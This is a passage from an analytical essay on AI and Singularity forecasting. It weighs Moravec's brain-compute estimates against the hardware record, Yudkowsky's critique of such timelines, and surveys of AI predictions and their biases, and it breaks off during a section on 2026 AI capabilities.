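In 2026 Goertzel said he had agreed with Kurzweil's 2029 date when Kurzweil published it in 2005. If so, he expected 2029 all along and thought people could achieve 2016 with a special effort, much as Yudkowsky once gave 2020 for AI built by others and 2005 for his own. That would explain the talks, but not the OpenCog schedule, which put human-level AGI in 2019–2021 without requiring a special effort.

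### Why 2029

Goertzel bases his current forecast largely on hardware. At the Panama summit, he said that an individual computer would probably have about the processing power of a human brain by 2029 or 2030 (Felton 2024, *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*). He expects the software to be ready at about that time because better computers let researchers try more ideas.

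This is a problem for his earlier forecasts. In 2001 he thought the available hardware was already "barely adequate" for a complete AI system. If that was right, AGI needs much less power than a brain has, and there is no reason to expect it in the year a computer matches the brain. If AGI does need a computer as powerful as the brain, a major software effort in 2006 would probably have been wasted. He could answer that many computers can work together, or that people could also have tried harder to make better chips, as he told Shapira they could have done in the 1990s. But including chip development in the effort would make it cost much more than $10 million a year.

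In the blog post *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a self-described non-expert found three arguments in the Panama talk: recent AI had improved exponentially, Kurzweil had shown that technology in general improves exponentially, and Hyperon offered a way to combine specialised programs into a general one. The blogger thought the first two were nearly the same argument, and a weak one, since airliners have not become faster in 50 years. He took the third more seriously but saw no reason to expect it to work within a few years, and guessed 20 to 30 years instead.

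Goertzel had acknowledged in the talk that he might be wrong and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits. This is better read as an honest statement of uncertainty than as the damning admission the blogger considered it, but the 2029 date does depend on ordinary computers being enough.

Reporters tended to emphasize Goertzel's earliest date. He said in Panama that 2029 or 2030 was most likely and 2027 was possible, but the headlines of Al-Sibai's article and Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* mention only 2027. Shortly before the summit, Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years* had reported a range that runs to 2032. Readers who rely on the 2027 headlines will think Goertzel was wrong if his forecast hasn't come true by the end of that year, even though he considered 2029 or 2030 more likely.

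He has also shortened his estimate of the time between AGI and something much smarter. In 2020 he allowed up to three years, and in 2024 "a few years". By 2026 he expected a massive increase in capability within 6 to 12 months, or perhaps sooner if the machine wasn't cautious about altering itself. If AGI arrived during 2029 and this latest estimate held, significantly superhuman machines would follow by the end of 2030, just inside Vinge's outer limit.

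## Computing power: the forecasts' main premise against the record

A forecaster can get a date from computing power by estimating how many operations a second the brain performs, projecting the growth of computing power, and finding the year when a computer will match the brain. Yudkowsky did this more than once, getting 2025 in one version and 2021 in another. Goertzel expects AGI at about the time an individual computer matches the brain, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the growth of hardware.

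The best-known version came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Vinge cited it in 1993, and Yudkowsky had read Moravec's book *Mind Children* at age twelve.

### Measuring the brain by the eye

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traces his interest to the early 1970s, when his mainframe was far too slow for even simple computer vision. His adviser John McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed. He compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got a rough figure of 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, which his colleagues considered horribly pessimistic.

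He later based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understand best. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
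4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>14</sup>.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had started from the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The fourth step is the weakest, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If it were 1/3,000, the same reasoning would make the brain a hundred times more powerful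 than Moravec estimated.

Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's job. He allowed each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Other estimates were much higher. Yudkowsky used 10<sup>17</sup> in the version that gave him a date of 2025, and Kurzweil used 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

In 1988 Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (He later remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000.) Vinge's limits of 2005 and 2030 are close to these dates, though he never said he took them from Moravec. In 1998 Moravec raised the target to 10<sup>14</sup> and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

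### How far the date moves

The wait until a computer matches the brain is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log<sub>2</sub>(brain ÷ computer). Moravec wrote in 1998 that the latest supercomputers could do a trillion, or 10<sup>12</sup>, calculations a second. He thought computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. With his 1998 supercomputer and the middle rate, the dates are:

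| Estimate of the brain (operations a second) | Brain ÷ computer | Doublings needed | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.1 | −3.3 | 1993 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 | 6.6 | 2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100,000 | 16.6 | 2023 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 2038 |

The experts' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by far more than a factor of ten, which makes the method less robust than it looks. A tenfold change in the estimate moves the date by only five years, so a forecaster can be wrong by that much and still get within a few years of the right date. A thousandfold change moves it by 15 years.

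In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". By Vinge's account, the participants generally agreed that minds could run on something other than brain tissue, but disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, computers would close the first gap in 15 years, by 2007, and the second in 50, by 2042.

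The majority agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Some of that range may reflect the price of the machine, since his dates were 18 years after the workshop for a supercomputer and 38 years after it for a personal computer.

### What computers reached

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a standard set of equations using 64-bit arithmetic. The chip speeds below are the manufacturer's ratings, which real programs rarely reach.

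| Year | Fastest supercomputer on the list | A leading Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A, 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | C2050, 1 × 10<sup>12</sup> (32-bit) |
| 2021 | Fugaku, 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | A100, 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> (16-bit) |
| 2026 | LineShine, 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | B200, 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> (16-bit) |

Part of the chips' improvement comes from using shorter numbers, which neural networks tolerate well. None of these speeds is exactly comparable to Moravec's instructions per second, but his method is too rough for the difference to matter much.

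China's LineShine took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026) and kept it in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). It was about five times as fast as Fugaku, the leader in 2021, so the top speed had taken slightly more than two years to double. The November list had 27 new machines, the fewest of any TOP500 list.

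Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) says most of the new hardware went to AI data centres, which rarely appear on the list. The list's figures are therefore not evidence of the levelling-off that Vinge in 1993 had called the main sign against his forecast. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research company Epoch AI that put the combined computing power of the two largest sites at that of 2.12 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so the larger site had a rating of at least 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second.

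Whether a forecast of parity came true depends on the estimate of the brain and the price of the computer:

| Forecast | Estimate of the brain | Computer | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Met by about 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Supercomputer | About 2008 | Met |
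| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Yudkowsky, before 2001 | 10<sup>17</sup> | Not specified | 2025 | Met by supercomputers by 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Missed |

Moravec himself recorded the first success. In 2004 engineers at Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million, and measured more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Yudkowsky has dated this milestone to 2008. The results at $1,000 come from graphics cards. In 2017 Nvidia sold one for $699 that was rated at 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and in January 2025 it launched another at $1,999, rated at just over 10<sup>14</sup>. By then $1,000 in 1998 money was worth about $1,950, though a buyer still needed the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was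 200 times Moravec's, and no $1,000 computer came close to it in 2023.

Goertzel's expectation that an individual computer will match the brain by 2029 or 2030 has the same ambiguity. By Moravec's estimate, a computer has already done so.

The most pessimistic estimate from the 1992 workshop can also be checked. The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, was one of Thinking Machines' own, at 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second. Multiplying that by the pessimists' factor of ten billion gives 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. LineShine falls short by a factor of more than 250, but the largest AI data centre exceeds that figure on paper if 16-bit operations count.

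### Parity without a thinking machine

Supercomputers passed Moravec's first estimate by 2004, but none of them was intelligent. The simplest explanation is that nobody was using them for AI. Moravec had expected this. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

Moravec recalls that AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, until around 1990, while the price of that speed fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands. As prices fell, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed Moravec's view that AI improves as researchers get more computing power. Hanson suggested an awkward implication, that one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing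 all the rest. AI companies later tried giving supercomputers to a few researchers, with machines that cost far more than $20 million.

A second reason is that the calculation gives the power needed to run a mind, and making one can take much more. Current AI systems learn by adjusting billions of numbers over very many examples. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its language model GPT-4. A computer as powerful as Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many. Moravec did imagine separate computers for training. These factory machines, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to every robot. One of them would have needed about six years to train GPT-4.

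Training also needs data. Moravec told Hanson that human intuition requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as computing power. A graph of processor speeds doesn't show when that knowledge will exist in a form computers can use, and in 1988 there was no World Wide Web to collect it from.

The largest omission was software. Moravec made some allowance for it in *Rise of the Robots*, where he predicted that machines running 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second would start to rival people only by 2050, decades after he expected cheap hardware to reach that speed. By 2003, Vinge considered software the strongest argument against the Singularity. He feared that people would never master the biological models that might allow the "teaching" or "embryonic development" of machines. De Garis's project had a similar problem. His hardware came fairly close to its target number of neurons,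 but his team had hardly any working modules to put in it.

Vinge's fear has proved too pessimistic, because neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, are now trained on a huge scale. His half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware has held up better. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Charlie Steiner pointed to data showing that a fixed chess program's playing strength grows roughly logarithmically with computing power. Chess programs still surpassed every human player, because computing power grew exponentially and programmers kept improving the programs.

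### "The Trick That Never Works"

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole method of dating AGI by comparison with the brain in a dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argues with an imaginary Moravec and then with an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had published a much more elaborate estimate by Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, how many training examples it would need and when someone could afford to train it. Her median date was 2050.

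Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The required power falls as knowledge grows, so the line representing the brain on such a graph should slope downwards, but nobody knows where it starts or how steeply it falls.

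He also compares computing power with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because everyone can see that computers and brains use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people accept forecasts based on matching the brain's computing power only because they know less about computation than about energy.

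The energy comparison goes a little too far, because electricity never held AI back, whereas a computer doing a million instructions a second was too slow for many tasks. An estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore suggest roughly when one obstacle will disappear, but it doesn't show how many others remain, so a forecaster can't derive a date from it.

Yudkowsky also noticed that 2050 was thirty years after 2020, the interval that Charles Platt had complained about to Vinge. He suspected that Vinge's "within thirty years" was a deliberate nod to Platt, and thought 2005–2030 should count as the real forecast. He now says of his own early dates that the correct answer in 1999 was "I don't know".

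Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, made the best case for focusing on hardware in the comments. He wrote that computing power had grown by many factors of ten while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few, so anyone forecasting AI from its inputs should pay most attention to computing power.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, asked whether old methods could match new ones if they had more computing power, for example whether a chatbot in the style of Eliza, from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computing power helps, and that the gains shrink beyond it. New methods extend the range. If he is right, hardware drives progress only while researchers keep finding methods that can use it, and a forecast based on hardware assumes that they will.

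Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared a program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995 with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, and modern hardware at less than a thousandth, so by this measure hardware had contributed much more. Software had contributed more to reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program could not make good use of so much extra computing power.

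Several readers also thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, but in the sentence Christiano quoted from *Mind Children*, the real Moravec gives that year only for a supercomputer with enough power. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who looked through the book, found that it predicted human-equivalent power in a personal computer in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. The fifty years end in 2038, so that forecast is still open.

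The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that Moravec's 1998 paper predicted brain-scale hardware for $1,000 sometime in the 2020s and treated such hardware as a precondition for research, without saying how long the research would take. Jacob Cannell, another reader, thought hardware had matched the brain or soon would, which left software as the main uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec had had ten more years to see his earlier prediction become less likely.

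Moravec's defenders were right about the hardware. He forecast the price of computing almost three decades ahead and was correct to within a few years, which is more accurate than any of the four forecasters' dates for a thinking machine. But on Gwern's reading, Moravec never claimed to know when the software would follow, so his success doesn't support forecasters who claimed they did.

### The dispute since 2021

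Since then, companies have spent heavily on training larger neural networks, and their systems have become much more capable. This supports Shulman, because extra computing power proved very useful once people had a method that could take advantage of it.

The record counts against one of Yudkowsky's guesses. He suspected that enlarging the exact GPT design to the size Cotra had calculated would produce something like GPT-4 "but not much better". Later language models went well beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed the designs and the training, so nobody has tested exactly what he described. One change was "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Yudkowsky had used it as an example of a technique that could make Cotra's calculation obsolete, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Many leading models now use it, which supports his argument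 that methods change what a given amount of hardware can do, even though he guessed wrong about the technique.

The success of training doesn't vindicate the dates based on when a computer would match one human brain. The largest AI data centre has the power of at least ten million human brains by Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and of 10,000 by Yudkowsky's old figure. Neither figure explains why language models took off in the 2020s instead of twenty years earlier or later.

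Only the pessimists at the 1992 workshop had an estimate that puts parity at about the present. This match does not show that they were right about the brain or that AI is arriving on schedule, because if computers had become intelligent in 2010, someone could have picked Moravec's estimate instead. Yudkowsky wrote that in 2040 somebody will claim that everything happened on trend, but that nobody can tell in advance which trend it will be.

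## Collections of AI predictions: whether these four are typical

Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel may have been unusually bad at predicting when AI advances would happen, or everyone may be bad at it. To find out, we need to compare their dates with many other people's.

The usual source for collected AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI*. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which paid for the data.

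### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Two researchers for the institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. They counted generously. An argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies went in as a prediction. Only 95 of the 257 could pass as dates for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year:

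1. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
3. If the source was a poll of experts, he took the median answer.
4. If the forecaster dated something more or less advanced than human-level AI and gave no other date, he used that date unchanged.

The first rule turns Vinge's range of 2005–2030 into 2017, a year he never singled out. The third discards all the disagreement within a poll. The fourth puts predictions of childlike and superhuman machines on the same graph, though Armstrong found about as many of one as of the other and hoped the errors would cancel. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement call because they could mean a range or an end date. For a forecast made in 1993, the range gives a midpoint of 2008, and the end date is 2023.

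The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, so at least one expert in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more.

However, predictions that AI was 16 to 25 years away were common. They made up 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) by people with relevant expertise and 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other amateurs. A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose about twenty years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but late enough that they will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

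Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the "AI winter", the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. The time between a prediction and its predicted date was distributed much the same way in these failed predictions as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing, and that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

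Research on expert judgement had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when AI will arrive usually has to wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress through steady work, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, and Moore's law is an extreme example. Nobody can predict when someone will have a new insight. Forecasters who base a date for AI on the growth of computing power treat AI as grind, often without showing that it needs no new insights.

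### What the collection cannot show

The study is good evidence that AI forecasters disagree, but it can't show which group is more accurate. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had failed, whoever made it. The 15 failures are closer to one observation than to 15, because the same fact refuted them all.

The comparisons also rest on few predictions. The gap between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the true difference between experts and amateurs could be large. Armstrong explained in comments on an earlier post about the same data, *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, that he had compared the graphs by eye because a formal test on so little data would give a false sense of certainty. The failed predictions also resemble the whole collection partly because they belong to it.

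Predicting the same wait each time is not always a sign of bias, either. Someone watching a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years should give it even odds of decaying within twenty years, and should give the same answer a decade later if it has not decayed. AI research is different because progress accumulates, so the predicted wait ought to get shorter eventually. But a forecaster who finds the problem harder than he thought can reasonably predict the same wait twice.

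People still use the study to discount forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it as evidence that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record". By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) holds that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. The second description fits the data better, because although forecasters have a record of failed early dates, their later ones can't be checked yet.

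### AGI researchers and everyone else

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, cleaned up the collection and analysed it again. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions instead of 95. The project removed duplicates, poll results, some predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few that the original had missed. Under the rule for repeats, all of Yudkowsky's dates from 1998 to 2001 would count as one prediction.

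It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints. For each prediction, the project recorded the first year in which the forecaster seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. "Within thirty years", written in 1993, becomes 2023 under this rule. For predictions made since 2000, the results differ greatly by profession:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
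| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers an explanation. Suppose a hundred students who know equally little about AGI guess its arrival date at random. Those who guess 2030 are more likely to make a career of it than those who guess 2150. Twenty years later, most people in the field would be optimists, even if their training hadn't changed their predictions.

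AGI researchers might instead be optimistic because they know more, and the data can't separate the two explanations. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias. The small groups at the top and bottom of the table are even weaker evidence, since six people are too few to show what futurists in general think.

The project also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that this is because people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. A scientist who expects nothing remarkable for eighty years has little reason to announce that publicly.

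### The 2009 conference survey

A survey avoids some of these problems, because the researchers choose whom to ask and put the same questions to everyone. Ben Goertzel helped to run one at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, AGI-09, and published the results as Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), *How long until human-level AI?*. (The third author, Ted Goertzel, is his father.)

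They questioned 21 people. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the rest worked at companies or independent research groups. One was a patent lawyer. All but four said they were doing AI research. The participants dated four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to pass as a person
- solving problems as well as a child in the third year of primary school
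- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

For each one, participants gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. Those who asked which Turing test was meant were told to imagine an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might use tricks to get through five minutes.

For the Turing test, the median participant gave a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Individual answers varied widely. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, the Slashdot user destinyland counted seven participants who expected Nobel-quality AI within twenty years, five of whom also expected superhuman intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post on the survey, notes that others answered "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence.

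The participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other three milestones, but disagreed on the order of those three. In their magazine summary of the results, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) quote one participant who thought a Nobel-level machine might come before one that passed the Turing test, because passing the test would also require faking human failings such as irrationality.

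One of the survey's results fits poorly with Goertzel's own forecast. The survey asked how participants' dates would change if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on AGI. (Because of a misprint, some participants read $1 billion.) The dates moved by only a few years. Several participants thought so much money would slow the work down, because researchers would turn to administration and fundraising. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Their doubts were probably sincere, since they would have received the money.

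In 2009, Goertzel was telling audiences that people could reach the Singularity by 2016 if they really tried. Most of his colleagues at the conference thought that effort on that scale would make little difference, and the median participant saw a 10% chance that an AI would pass even a Turing test by 2020. Goertzel was therefore optimistic even compared with a group that was probably self-selected for optimism.

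A 2006 poll suggests how strong that selection might be. Its organisers asked academics at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Most of these academics did not work on AGI, and 41% answered "more than 50 years" while another 41% answered "never". However, simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing a Turing test, so some of the difference comes from the question.

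### Just in time to live forever

Another theory is that forecasters choose dates that would save their own lives. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes kept neither the data nor a written version of the talk.

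The writer Kevin Kelly tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the Singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed the "Maes-Garreau Law", that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had made a similar observation.

Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes had noticed. A twenty-year-old who predicts anything less than sixty years away will probably satisfy it, whatever he thinks about death. Kelly's own data hardly supported even that, since the predicted date fell within the forecaster's lifetime in only half his cases, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

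His list was unreliable too. It gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probabilities over the whole 21st century and beyond. For Yudkowsky it gave 2005, the start of his range of 2005–2020. It listed Marvin Minsky under 2070, though he had also given an estimate of 5 to 500 years. It omitted people such as I. J. Good, who had predicted the same event without using the word "Singularity". These errors matter most for the claim that dates cluster just before death, because testing it requires a meaningful year for each person. Yudkowsky could have expected to be alive in both 2005 and 2020, so his entry fits the weaker law either way.

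Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the estimated death. If the dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window, so there is little sign of a cluster.

Sotala also checked the weaker claim, that most predictions place AI's arrival within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming each forecaster lives to 80. This was true of 31 of 65 predictions, and of 19 of 46 when he counted only each person's earliest. Both figures are below half, so the claim is false for this collection.

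If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old should expect to wait about fifty years and a sixty-year-old about twenty, so age and waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the theory might still hold for predictions of mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save the forecaster's life, whereas a merely human-level machine would not.

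That makes the four men natural cases to examine. The table lists one prominent date from each and uses Sotala's assumption that a person lives for 80 years.

| Forecaster | Born | Date | His age that year | Distance from the year he turns 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1944 | 2030 | 86 | 6 years after |
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2021 | 42 | 38 years before |
| Goertzel | 1966 | 2016 | 50 | 30 years before |
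| De Garis | 1947 | After 2050 | Over 100 | At least 23 years after |

None of the four forecasts falls within five years. Vinge's comes closest. His other date, 2023, when he would have been 79, would have qualified easily, but Armstrong's midpoint of 2017 would not. This comparison is weak evidence because the result depends on which of Vinge's dates one uses.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel expected to live to see the event, but they were young enough to do so with almost any date they might have picked. De Garis contradicts the theory, since he wanted artilects but expected to die before anyone built one. (His war could not count as a favourable prediction in any case.)

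### Their waiting times against the rest

In the AI Impacts version of the collection, the median forecaster expected to wait thirty years. Apart from six very early predictions, which were all more optimistic than that, people writing before and after 2000 gave similar waits. The four men's main forecasts compare like this:

| Forecast | Wait in years | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: within thirty years | 30 | Other people |
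| Yudkowsky, 1999: 2020 | 21 | Other people |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: about 2008 | 7 | Mainly his own institute |
| Goertzel, 2001: about 2005 | 4 | His own team |
| Goertzel, 2006: 2016 | 10 | Anyone who really tried |
| De Garis, 2001: no artilect before about 2031 | Over 30 | Other people |

Vinge's thirty-year forecast is exactly the median, so it was typical, although he became unusually famous. Armstrong's method treats his interval as a wait of 24 years, which is also within the most common range. De Garis was more cautious than most about artilects, though he kept predicting household robots twenty years ahead. Goertzel was far more optimistic than most, as was Yudkowsky in 2001.

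The predicted waits were shortest when the forecaster planned to do the work himself. Yudkowsky gave other researchers 21 years in 1999, but in 2001 he gave himself about seven. De Garis, who expected artilects to take longer, gave his own billion-neuron brain eight years. Armstrong and Sotala mention a consistent finding, that managers often estimate a project's length well when they aren't directly involved in it. Six forecasts by four men can't prove that involvement skewed their estimates, but it explains their dates better than fear of death does.

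### Why four cases give no error rate

These four men's failures don show that most singularity forecasts fail, because people remember the four partly for the boldness of their claims. Suppose a hundred forecasters each name a different year from 2001 to 2100, and the predicted machine arrives in 2050. Forty-nine of them were too early and fifty too late, so the group as a whole had almost no bias. If newspapers had quoted only the four earliest forecasts, the public would have seen only failures.

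The four were not independent, either. Yudkowsky took up Vinge's idea, Goertzel worked with both de Garis and Yudkowsky's institute, and several relied on the same trend in computer hardware. Even four independent forecasters chosen at random would show little about forecasts in general, because if half of all such forecasts fail, all four would fail one time in sixteen.

Measuring an error rate requires a list of forecasters, including cautious ones, made before anyone knows who was right. The conference surveys come closer to this than any collection of famous quotations. In the next survey, in 2011, the writer James Barrat and Goertzel got answers from 60 of the more than 200 people registered, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, so at the end of 2029 it will be clear what fraction of the respondents were too early.

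## AI capabilities in 2026 and the forecasts that remain open

Most of the forecasts that Vinge and Goertzel left open come due at about the same time as that survey. Vinge's outer limit is the end of 2030, and Goertzel's dates for AGI fall mostly between 2027 and 2030. (De Garis has open forecasts too, but they concern a war and an industry.)

AI improved so fast in 2026 that some forecasters now expect something close to Vinge's event in 2027. Others think the measurements behind that expectation barely reflect real work.

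### A test that one weakness can fail

By Vinge's 2007 definition, a superhuman machine must surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", so it fails if people are still better in even one. The standard for AGI is much lower, because a machine with roughly human ability can meet it while being worse than a good professional at many things. Vinge didn't say which humans the machine had to surpass. The best ones are the sensible comparison, since beating only beginners at chess wouldn't count as surpassing people at it.

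The AI of late 2026 fails Vinge's test, although it is extremely good at some things. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In the same post he calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but if good novelists still write better than Claude, then Claude isn't superhuman in Vinge's sense, even if it has proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

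Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check the answer. Companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm. The Riemann Hypothesis was already famous, so the proof also doesn't show whether Claude can tell which problems are worth working on.

### How long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models mostly on software tasks. It gives each model a "time horizon", which it works out like this:

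1. People do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. For many of the longest tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the success rate changes with the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of these figures:

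| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
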